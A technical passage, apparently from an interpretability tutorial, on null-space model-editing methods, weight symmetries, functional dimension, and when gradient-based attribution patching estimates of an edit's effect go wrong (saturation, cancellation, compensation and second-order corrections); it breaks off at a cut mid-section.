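No single ratio separates a negligible change from a real one, but a random edit gives a useful comparison. If $D$ has $d$ columns and random entries, then $\|Dx\|$ is typically about $\|D\|_F \|x\| / \sqrt{d}$. If $\|Dx\|$ is far below this, the edit acts mostly on directions that are nearly absent from the test inputs. Even then, rounding may not erase the change. If the layer stores its output in bfloat16, changing every entry by 0.01% changes the stored value of only 1% to 3% of entries, but that is still dozens of entries in a vector of several thousand.

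If an edit covers several matrices, the researcher can use inputs recorded from the unedited run as long as the change in every matrix's output is exactly zero. Once one matrix's output changes, later matrices receive different inputs, and the researcher has to record those again with the earlier edits in place.

A clearly nonzero ratio shows only that the edit changed the output of its own matrix. Later layers may not read that change.

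### Editing models inside a null space

Some researchers deliberately choose edits with $DK = 0$. Model editing aims to change one fact that a language model has learned and leave everything else alone. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual view, in which the second matrix of an MLP works as a lookup table. The input vector is a key, which encodes something like "CEO of Tesla", and the output vector is a value, which encodes the answer. The edit should give the chosen keys new values without changing the values of any other keys.

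AlphaEdit, a method that Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to guarantee this with a projection. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys whose values should stay the same. Researchers usually collect these by running the model on a large sample of text, such as 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. If $P$ is a projection matrix with $PK_0 = 0$, any edit $D$ can be replaced by $DP$, and

$$(W + DP)K_0 = WK_0.$$

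AlphaEdit builds $P$ from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which is much smaller than $K_0$ when there are many keys. It keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, because the stored keys have almost no component in those directions. The projection is $P = UU^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors it kept.

The guarantee is exact only if those eigenvalues are zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that $K_0K_0^\top$ is typically full rank. The stored keys then have some component in every direction, so no nonzero edit leaves all their values unchanged. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero.

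In the two-by-two example, suppose the stored keys are (1, 2) and (1, 1.9). The eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ are about 9.6 and 0.001. The threshold treats the smaller one as zero, so it allows edits along that eigenvector. An edit of size 1 in that direction changes each stored value by about 0.02, and a hundred such edits in the same direction change each value by about 2.

There is also a general bound. If $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

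$$\|DPK_0\|_F^2 = \sum_{\lambda_i < \tau} \lambda_i \|Du_i\|^2 \le \tau\, \|DP\|_F^2.$$

With $\tau = 0.02$, a single edit can change the stored values by up to 14% of the edit's size. If the code averages over the stored keys instead of summing over them, the 14% limit applies to the root-mean-square change per key. The limit is small for one edit but grows with each further edit.

Liu and colleagues measured this growth. They define knowledge leakage as $\|(W + D)K_0 - V_0\|_F$, where $V_0 = WK_0$ holds the original values. This equals $\|DK_0\|_F$, the numerator of the ratio above. They made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B, using CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts for a model to adopt. AlphaEdit's leakage was above zero, kept growing, and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an older method that penalises changes to the stored values but doesn't use a projection. They did not divide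 by $\|WK_0\|_F$, so the leakage figures are better evidence of the trend within one model than of how serious the change is.

The paper's own method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty and keeps the projection. It also recomputes $P$ periodically so that the projection protects earlier edits too. The table gives the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the edited model ranked the new answer first.

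| Model | Edits made | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |

On Qwen3 and Llama 3, the method with the theoretical guarantee had collapsed by 5,000 edits, while MEMIT still worked. The damage went beyond the edited facts. After 5,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 59.0 on MMLU with BetaEdit, but only 10.0 when BetaEdit's leakage penalty was removed. The score is F1 averaged over the answer options, so a model that gave the same letter to every four-option question would get about 10.

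It is less clear how much of the collapse comes from leakage. Keeping the penalty but no longer recomputing $P$ also brought Llama 3 down to 10.0, so controlling leakage from the original keys wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. On GPT-J, removing either the penalty or the recomputation lowered the rate of successful edits at 5,000 by less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues call the penalty essential, and the results for two of their three models support this.

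A projection built from one set of keys also gives no protection to others. Lyu and colleagues tracked $\|PK_p\|_F$, where $K_p$ holds the keys of facts edited so far, and found that it grew steadily under AlphaEdit's fixed projection. Some of this growth is automatic, because every edit adds a column to $K_p$. Still, a large value means that new edits are free to disturb the old ones. EvoEdit removes each edited fact's directions from $P$ as it goes, which kept the value orders of magnitude lower over 10,000 edits. (Lyu and colleagues describe the accumulated key matrix as rank-deficient, which seems to contradict the claim of full rank. In practice, they also find that singular values are rarely exactly zero, and they use a threshold too.)

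*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a method for correcting medical image classifiers, uses a much smaller stored set. By default it protects 500 images, and only at one position, a special token that summarises the image. The 500 stored vectors span at most 500 directions, so they leave an exact null space if the weight matrix has more than 500 input dimensions. But the same weights also process the image's patches, which the projection doesn't protect. Accuracy on new images fell on five of the six benchmarks, by between 0.36 and 5.68 percentage points. The largest drop is only about 8 images out of 141. The results don't show how much of the loss comes from unprotected positions, from new images or from the eigenvalue threshold of 0.01.

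A larger stored set protects more inputs, but only approximately once it is too large to leave an exact null space.

If a projected edit leaves a benchmark score unchanged, the projection may have worked. The unchanged score is no evidence that the benchmark doesn't depend on the edited matrix, because an unprojected edit of the same size to the same matrix might change the score a lot. Computing $DK$ on the benchmark's prompts shows whether the projection explains the unchanged score.

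### Edits that change a matrix but not the function

An edit can also give a large $DK$ but leave the network's output unchanged on every input, because one part of the edit cancels another. The simplest case is the ReLU rescaling that can turn an average unit into a dormant one. This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$.

Unit C in the three-unit network has a pre-activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, which gives a metric of 3. Tripling its incoming weights and bias raises the metric to 9. Dividing its outgoing weight by three lowers it to 1. Making both changes leaves it at 3. Each change passes the $DK$ check on its own matrix and has reach, but the combined edit has no reach.

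SiLU and GELU units don't have this symmetry, because they curve gradually. But a gated unit such as $\mathrm{SiLU}(a \cdot x)(b \cdot x)$ has a related one. Its second factor is linear, so multiplying $b$ by a nonzero constant $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged.

Attention heads have many more symmetries. A head scores how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$ by multiplying their vectors by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ and taking the dot product:

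$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j.$$

Only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ matters. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^\top W_K$ gives

$$(AW_Q)^\top (A^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

For example, doubling every query and halving every key leaves the output unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 entries, $A$ has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ entries that can vary independently without affecting the output.

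If the query and key calculations include biases, those need the same transformation. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, then take the dot product. In these models $A$ must commute with the rotations, which reduces the 4,096 free directions to 64 if each pair of entries rotates at a different speed. If several query heads share one key matrix, they all need the same $A$. Some models also normalise each query and key to a standard size, so doubling the query matrix has almost no effect even without a matching change to the keys.

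To catch these cases, the researcher can apply the whole edit and compare outputs at the first point where both halves have acted, which is the MLP's output for a rescaled unit and the attention scores for queries and keys. The difference may not be exactly zero, because dividing by 3 introduces rounding errors, but it should be about that small.

### Counting the edits that have no effect

The same question can be asked about all of a network's weights and biases at once: how many independent small changes leave its output alone? Let $\theta$ be the list of all $p$ parameters, and $F_\theta(X)$ the outputs on a finite set of inputs $X$, stacked into one vector. The number of independent ways that small parameter changes can alter those outputs is the rank of the Jacobian,

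$$\mathrm{rank}\, \frac{\partial F_\theta(X)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, define a network's functional dimension as the largest rank, over all finite input sets $X$, of the Jacobian of the outputs on $X$ with respect to the network's $p$ parameters. If the functional dimension is $r$, then $p - r$ independent directions in parameter space have no first-order effect on the network's output for any input.

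One of their examples has seven parameters:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b) + f\,\mathrm{ReLU}(cx + d) + g\big).$$

With $d = -1$ and the other six parameters set to 1, the output is flat at 1 for $x$ below −1, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, and then rises with slope 2. Five numbers describe this shape: the height of the flat part, the two bends and the two slopes. The functional dimension is therefore 5, and the other two dimensions of parameter space correspond to rescaling the two hidden units.

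A finite test set can give a much lower rank, for two reasons. Each input adds only as many rows to the Jacobian as the network has outputs, so the rank can't exceed the number of inputs times the number of outputs. The inputs may also miss the region of input space where a parameter affects the output.

| Test inputs | Rank | Independent directions with no first-order effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any number below −1 | 1 | 6 |
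| Two or more between −1 and 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Two or more between −1 and 1, and two or more above 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, plus one below −1 | 5 | 2 |

A million test inputs below −1 would still give a rank of 1. A small edit to $e$ doesn't change the output on any of them, but it does change the output everywhere above −1. In contrast, no choice of inputs can reveal the two rescalings.

The functional dimension also depends on the parameter values. With $c = f = 1$ and the other five parameters at −1, the output is zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 1, so two numbers describe it and the functional dimension is 2. The first hidden unit is active when $x$ is below −1, but the output ReLU is off there. At $x = -3$, for example, the unit's activation is 2 and the output's pre-activation is −3. Changing $e$ from −1 to −0.5 raises that pre-activation to −2, and the output remains zero even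 though the edit passes the $DK$ check. Changing $e$ to 1 would make the output positive.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists four ways a ReLU network can have more redundancy than rescaling and reordering its units would give. One is that two units in adjacent layers are never active together, so a small change to the weight between them has no effect. Each unit can still be active often, so checking units individually for inactivity won't find the problem. The other causes are units that never activate, later ReLUs that remove distinctions made by earlier layers, and inputs to a layer that all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. In the last case, a unit's incoming weights can change in directions orthogonal to that subspace without affecting the output. This is the $DK = 0$ condition again, but for every input the network could receive.

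To see how common such redundancy is, they generated 5,000 random networks for each of several shapes and estimated the functional dimension from a large sample of inputs. With four layers, 25% of networks of width 5 and 66% of networks of width 15 reached the maximum. With six layers, the shares fell to 1% and 5%. Sampling can only underestimate the dimension, by missing some directions, so the true shares may be higher. These networks were also tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about a trained language model.

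### What the 2026 identifiability theorem covers

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, settle what the maximum is for nearly all fully connected ReLU networks. They call a setting of the parameters identifiable if the only other settings that compute the same function come from reordering units within a layer or rescaling them. Their theorem states that if the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, there is an open set of identifiable settings, meaning that some identifiable setting stays identifiable under any sufficiently small change. It follows that the largest functional dimension for such an architecture is

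$$p - (\text{number of hidden units}),$$

with one dimension lost to the rescaling of each hidden unit.

The "most" in the title refers to architectures, not to parameter settings. An open set can be a small part of the parameter space, and the theorem doesn't show that training ends up in it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of parameter settings that have extra redundancy even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. So even when every unit is necessary, further weight edits may have no effect. The theorem doesn't cover attention, gated units or normalisation, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

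For an identifiable network, the theorem guarantees only that any edit other than a reordering or rescaling changes the output on some input, which may be far from the test set. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and one output has 661 parameters and 40 hidden units, so its functional dimension can be as high as 621. On 500 test inputs the rank is at most 500, which leaves at least 161 independent directions with no first-order effect on the test outputs. Rescaling accounts for 40 of them. If the network has the full dimension of 621, the other 121 or more do change the function, and a different choice of test inputs would show it.

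## Estimating an edit's effect from gradients

The rank of the Jacobian determines how many directions have no first-order effect on the output. A researcher can use the gradient to estimate how much a particular edit will change the metric without running the edit. This takes so little compute that the researcher can estimate the effect at every site in a network at once, but an estimate near zero can be badly wrong.

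### The first-order estimate

Let $m(a)$ be the metric as a function of the activation $a$ at the site, with the input and the rest of the network fixed. An edit that changes $a$ to $a + \delta$ has the true effect

$$\Delta = m(a + \delta) - m(a).$$

The first-order estimate multiplies the gradient by the change that the edit makes:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta.$$

In the three-unit network, the gradient with respect to the activations is (0, 2, 1.5). Zeroing C's activation is the edit (0, 0, −2), so the estimate is −3. The estimate is exact because the metric is linear in the activations.

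Recording the gradient and the edit separately helps show why an estimate is zero. Zeroing either A or B gives an estimate of zero, but only A's gradient is zero.

The gradient also gives the largest first-order effect that any edit of length $r$ at the site can have. This maximum is $r\,\|\nabla m(a)\|$, and it comes from an edit along the gradient. In the example, the maximum is 2.5 for an edit of length 1. If a planned edit's estimated effect is near zero but the maximum is large, a different edit of the same length would probably change the metric.

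For an edit $D$ to a weight matrix $W$, let $x_t$ be the vector that the matrix receives at position $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the metric with respect to the matrix's output there. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_t g_t^\top D x_t = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial m}{\partial W_{ij}}\, D_{ij},$$

where $D$ should be the edit that survived rounding. The left-hand form takes the change at the edited matrix, $Dx_t$, and weights it by the metric's sensitivity to that change. The two-by-two edit in the previous section has $Dx = (1, 2)$ on the input (1, 1), so it clearly changes its own matrix's output. If $g = (2, -1)$, the estimated effect on the metric is still $2 - 2 = 0$.

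### One backward pass for every site

Backpropagation works back from the metric towards the input, computing the gradient at each step from the gradient at the step after it, so a single backward pass gives the gradient at every site along the way. Nanda used this to approximate patching in *Attribution Patching*, which gave the method its name. For a patch, $\delta$ is the difference between the site's activations on two prompts. The method needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch. After that, each site's estimate takes only a multiplication and a sum.

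Patching every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. There are even more individual MLP units to patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of unit and position in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

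Estimates within a layer add up, so the estimate for a whole attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. This doesn't hold across layers, because an edit in layer 7 changes what layer 8 receives.

Before trusting thousands of estimates, a researcher should compare a few of them with small edits that actually run. For a small number $h$, such as 0.01,

$$\frac{m(a + h\delta) - m(a - h\delta)}{2h} \approx \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta.$$

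The test sites should include some with large estimates, since two zeros can agree even if the code is broken. The runs should use float32, because bfloat16 can round a 1% edit away. If the two sides disagree at both $h = 0.01$ and $h = 0.001$, the likely causes are a gradient taken at the wrong tensor, a gap in the recorded calculation, or a discrete choice that the edit has switched. If they agree at 0.01 but the full edit's effect is very different from the estimate, the code is probably fine and the network's response is too curved for the estimate to be accurate.

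### Keeping a separate estimate for each input

Effects of opposite sign on different inputs can cancel in an average, as with He and Liu's gradient score. If the estimate is +2 on half the prompts and −2 on the other half, the average is zero.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} |\hat\Delta_n|.$$

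In the example this gives 2. The result is never smaller than the absolute value of the plain average, so it can overstate an edit's effect on average performance. In a reach check, overstating the effect is safer than understating it. The same precaution applies to the full intervention run, because a metric averaged over prompts can show no effect even if the edit changed the metric on every prompt.

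When a researcher tests a weight edit on a batch of prompts, the software usually sums the weight gradients over all the prompts, and the separate gradients can't be recovered from the sum. Opposite effects on different prompts can then cancel. Recording $g_t$ and $x_t$ and computing $g_t^\top D x_t$ for each prompt avoids this problem without another backward pass. Summing over positions within one prompt is fine because they all affect the same output. If their contributions have opposite signs, the edit's effects on that output do offset each other to first order.

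### Patching and ablation make different changes

A researcher can't use a patching estimate to predict the result of an ablation, even though both use the same gradient. The edit is different. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* works this out for a component that adds $\alpha(x)\,v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha(x)$ is the component's level on input $x$. The output is linear in the residual stream and changes by $\beta$ for each unit of $\alpha$. If the patch copies the component's value from a donor input into the run on a receiver input, then

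$$\text{effect of the patch} = \beta\,\big(\alpha(x_{\text{donor}}) - \alpha(x_{\text{receiver}})\big),$$

$$\text{effect of the ablation} = -\beta\,\alpha(x_{\text{receiver}}).$$

So a patch changes the output by the difference between the component's contributions on two inputs, while zero ablation changes it by the component's contribution on one of them. The table shows three cases with $\beta = 1$.

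| Level on donor | Level on receiver | Effect of patch | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The top row is a constantly active component, and the middle row is one that is off on the receiver.

The bottom row comes from a construction in the paper. Suppose three such components contribute to an output of −1 on the receiver, and the sign of the output decides the answer. Patching any one component raises the output to 0.5 and flips the answer, while ablating any one raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Ablating all three raises it to 0.5. The effects add up, so nothing in this example compensates for an ablated component.

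The paper also reports an experiment on a small trained transformer, which saw a list of keys with their values and then a query. A marker in the query showed whether the displayed key was the true one or a scrambled version. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped 85% of the answers on 20 pairs of inputs. Ablating the weights behind the same site left 57% of answers correct on the receiver's kind of query. The 43% error rate is far from a null result, but the ablation alone would make the site seem less important than the patch suggests.

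The same reasoning covers some weight edits exactly. Removing a direction $u$ of length 1 from a component's output matrix, so that $W$ becomes $W(I - uu^\top)$, subtracts $(u \cdot a)\,Wu$ from what the component writes, where $a$ is the activation that the matrix multiplies. The level is then $u \cdot a$, which can be computed from recorded activations. For a single component, the weight edit and the matching activation edit should give the same output. In the paper's tests on five trained networks, the outputs differed by at most 0.000008 logits. The difference reached 6.6 logits when the two versions used directions estimated from different data. Comparing the versions with the same directions in both is therefore a good test that the weight-editing code removes what it should.

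### Saturation

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole edit. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}.$$

This function rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Moving $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers $f$ by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the estimated fall is 0.034, almost thirty times too small. A researcher who saw only this gradient might conclude that $x$ barely matters. For the reverse edit, the slope at $x = 0$ is 5, so the estimated rise is 5, about five times too large.

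Attention saturates in the same way. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and one token's score is 6 higher than the other's. Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.9975. If a patch to that token's key changes the gap from 6 to −6, its weight falls to 0.0025. The slope at the starting point is about 0.0025 per unit of score, so the estimated fall for this 12-unit change is about 0.03, while the true fall is 0.995.

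Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They fixed this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for everything after them:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_A m \cdot (A_{\text{patched}} - A),$$

where $A$ is the list of attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In the example they plot, it accounts for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching.

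The same idea works for ordinary units. Raising unit B's bias by 2 in the three-unit network raises the metric by 2, but the gradient before the ReLU is zero, so the estimate is zero too. The new activation is easy to calculate and rises from 0 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$. Multiplying that change of 1 by the gradient after the ReLU, which is 2, gives the correct effect of 2.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how much first-order estimates differ from the effects of real patches at several kinds of site. The right-hand column uses a correction explained later in this section.

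| Site | Models tested | Median error, gradient only | Median error, second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4 | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| MLP unit, after its activation function | 2 | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| MLP unit, before its activation function | 3 | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42–45% | 14% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 1 | 46% | 16% |

Nanda had found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, where the estimates were good for head outputs but poor for the residual stream and the first layer's MLP. The suggested reason is that normalisation layers respond to the size of a change relative to the whole residual stream, so replacing most of the stream takes the network far from the point where the gradient was computed.

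Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps later in the network rather than from curvature at the patched component. This is plausible for attention head outputs, which have no activation function at the site, but doubtful for MLP units. Patching a unit before its activation function has the same true effect as patching it afterwards, because the function turns one change into the other. Yet in Pythia-2.8B the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, so the function probably causes most of the larger error. Zhang and Wang's evidence against this is that the local formula $\frac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$ predicts the error badly, which isn't surprising because the formula leaves out how strongly the unit's output affects the metric.

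### Cancellation

A component can affect the metric directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that read its output. If the two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating one can bring the estimated total close to zero. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the true indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −4.99, an error of 11%, the estimated total is 0.01, one fiftieth of the true value.

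Kramár and colleagues look for this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. They do a separate backward pass for each of the network's $L$ layers, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and combine the results as

$$\frac{1}{L - 1} \sum_{\ell = 1}^{L} |\hat\Delta_\ell|.$$

If the indirect effect in the example runs entirely through layer 7, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5 instead of 0.01. In a 12-layer network the combined score is then about 0.46. This happens to be close to the true effect of 0.5, but in general the score only shows that large effects may be cancelling out to give a small total.

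Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect to test whether cancellation explained the worst misses. Among MLP units with a direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Of the three most serious misses that their method corrected, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits cancellation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

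Real effects can also cancel. If a component's direct effect on the metric is 5 and its indirect effect is −5, the full patch gives a null result, and a more accurate estimate would not change that. Estimates computed with some paths blocked can still show that the component affects the metric along separate paths.

### Compensation

With compensation the error usually goes the other way, and the gradient predicts an effect that the full ablation doesn't produce. Suppose a component has activation $a = 1$ and a backup turns on when $a$ falls below 0.7:

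$$m(a) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - a).$$

Lowering $a$ to 0.9 lowers the metric by 0.1, as the gradient predicts. The gradient also predicts that zeroing the component will lower the metric by 1, but the backup supplies 0.7, so the metric falls by only 0.3. This 70% compensation matches the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite for real backup heads.

Nanda describes a case in GPT-2 Small where ablating a head that copies a name to the output (head 9 in layer 9) causes other heads in later layers to contribute noticeably more to the answer. Nanda believes that dropout, which randomly switched off some attention weights during GPT-2's training, encouraged this, and reports that redundancy seems weaker in newer models, which mostly train without dropout. The gradient's error can be useful in such cases, because a full ablation may show little effect when the backup compensates, while the first-order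 estimate still indicates that the head is important.

A gradient includes compensation from later components that respond to even a small change in the edited activation, but it misses compensation that starts only after a larger change. To measure how much later components compensate, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding them at their unedited values. If the metric now drops, the original ablation had no effect because later components compensated for it.

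### Averaging gradients along the path

If the slope changes during an edit, a natural remedy is to measure it at several points on the way. The exact effect is the average slope along the straight line from $a$ to $a + \delta$:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla m(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt.$$

This technique is called integrated gradients, and it was first used to divide a prediction among a model's input features. The parts add up to the full change in the prediction, a property Sarpong and Commey (2026) call completeness in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by averaging over a few points. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, averaging the slope at $x = 0.1$, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives an estimated fall of 0.953, close to the true 0.993.

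Computing gradients at several points along the path is rarely useful for a single edit, because the path ends at the edited run, where one forward pass gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Measuring each head's exact effect by patching takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

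Path averaging takes less compute when all components move along the path together, because each backward pass then gives gradients for every site. The result no longer describes an edit to one component, since the others change too, but it can still be useful for ranking sites.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of ranking for the connections between components in GPT-2 Small. For one connection, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Instead of following that path, their method chooses each step from the gradient of the difference between the current output and the output at the end of the path. They kept the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores and replaced the values of the rest with those from a corrupted prompt. They then measured what percentage of the model's performance remained.

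| How the connections were scored | Performance kept, indirect object | Performance kept, greater-than | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| Five points on a straight path | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| Five points on an adaptive path | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

In the indirect object task, a sentence names two people and says that one of them decided to give something away, and the model has to supply the other person's name. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one already mentioned.

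The adaptive path ranked connections clearly better on the indirect object task, but this is weaker evidence that its individual scores are accurate. The metric barely changes on flat stretches of a straight path, so they leave the integral correct and only use up some of the five points where the gradient is sampled. The adaptive method also multiplies its average gradient by the overall change in activation instead of by each step along its curved path, so its scores need not add up to the true effect. A low score therefore doesn't show that a connection can't affect the output.

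### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang estimate how fast the slope is changing. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the site (the Hessian). The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla m(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The software can compute $H\delta$ without building the whole of $H$ by taking the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiating the result. For a large edit, the method can divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one. If the second derivatives change smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

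The example with $f$ shows how much difference the steps can make.

| Method, starting at $x = 1$ | Backward passes | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1 | −0.034 |
| Second-order correction | 2 | −0.118 |
| Second-order correction in 5 steps | 10 | −0.867 |
| Gradient averaged at 10 midpoints | 10 | −0.983 |
| True change | – | −0.993 |

One correction is nowhere near enough here, but its size relative to the original estimate is a clear warning. Zhang and Wang turn this into a reliability score:

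$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 2.5, so the correction is two and a half times as large as the estimate. They recommend a threshold of around 0.3 and report the results of correcting only the components above it.

| Model | Components above the threshold | Reduction in median error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% |
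| Gemma 2 2B | 19.0% | 30.1% |

These gains are modest. Correcting every attention head reduced the median error by 72% in Pythia-410M and by about 90% in the other two models. The score already contains the correction, so anyone who has the score can correct the estimate without extra computation. Selective correction therefore doesn't save computation, although Zhang and Wang present it as a way to do so. The score makes more sense as a way to choose which sites to test with a full intervention run.

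For that purpose it is useful but noisy. On a sample of attention heads and MLP units in Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. It worked for a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names. Patching this head has a true effect of 0.765 on the indirect object task, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's score was 1.32, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

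The correction can fail on harder cases. The next table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Ten points on a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
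| Gemma 2 2B, factual questions | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Taking five steps fixed the overshoot but left an error of 18%. Curvature may not be the cause of this remaining error, because a path average should approach the true effect as the number of points grows, yet using 35 points instead of 10 left the error at 18.5%. Curvature may also not be the cause of the 41% error that remains for Gemma.

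The correction for a single head also takes more compute than patching that head exactly, since Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head. They describe a batched version that covers all heads with two backward passes per prompt. It edits every component at once and then splits up the product $H\delta$. Each head's share then includes its interactions with the edits to all the other heads, so it isn't quite the correction for patching that head alone.

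The correction also cannot fix every mistaken estimate of zero. On the flat side of a ReLU, the gradient and all the second derivatives at the site are zero, so for the edit to unit B's bias, both the estimate and the correction are zero, while the true effect is 2. The score is undefined when the estimate is zero, and Zhang and Wang treat such a component as flagged. Their theory gives a limit on the absolute error, but the limit depends on how quickly the second derivatives change, which they could measure at only three points along each edit. The error exceeded the resulting limit for about 18% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2, mostly in the first layer.

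### When a small estimate calls for a full run

Running one edit takes one forward pass per prompt, less work than any of these corrections. A researcher who intends to report that a particular site doesn't matter should therefore run the edit itself, however small the estimate. Estimates are useful when there are too many sites to test one by one. Nanda argues that missing an important component is then worse than a false alarm, because running the edit will expose a false alarm.

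An estimate counts as small if it is below the smallest effect that would change the researcher's conclusion. It needs no further run if the edit leaves the site's value unchanged on every test input, or if no path leads from the site to the metric. In other cases, a small estimate justifies a full run if any of the following holds:

- The estimate is exactly zero, which often means that the site feeds into a flat part of an activation function.
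- The reliability score is above about 0.3, or the gradient from the other prompt in the pair gives a much larger estimate.
- Blocking the gradient through one later layer produces a much larger estimate.
- The edit could change a discrete choice, such as which experts a router selects.

Thousands of sites can still have small estimates and no warning sign. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of these sites together and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed. They need more than one subset because a large positive effect and a large negative one can cancel when they fall in the same subset, which is unlikely to happen every time.

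## Directions that later layers do not read

An edit can change the activations at a site a lot and still leave the logits almost unchanged, because later layers don't read the direction in which it moves them. Decomposing the Jacobian shows which directions these are and how much of an edit lies along them. (The null spaces used in model editing contain inputs to the edited matrix, whereas these concern what happens after the site.)

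### Splitting an edit by its effect on the logits

If the activation at the site has $d$ entries, the Jacobian $J$ from the site to the logits has $d$ columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. A singular value decomposition writes it as

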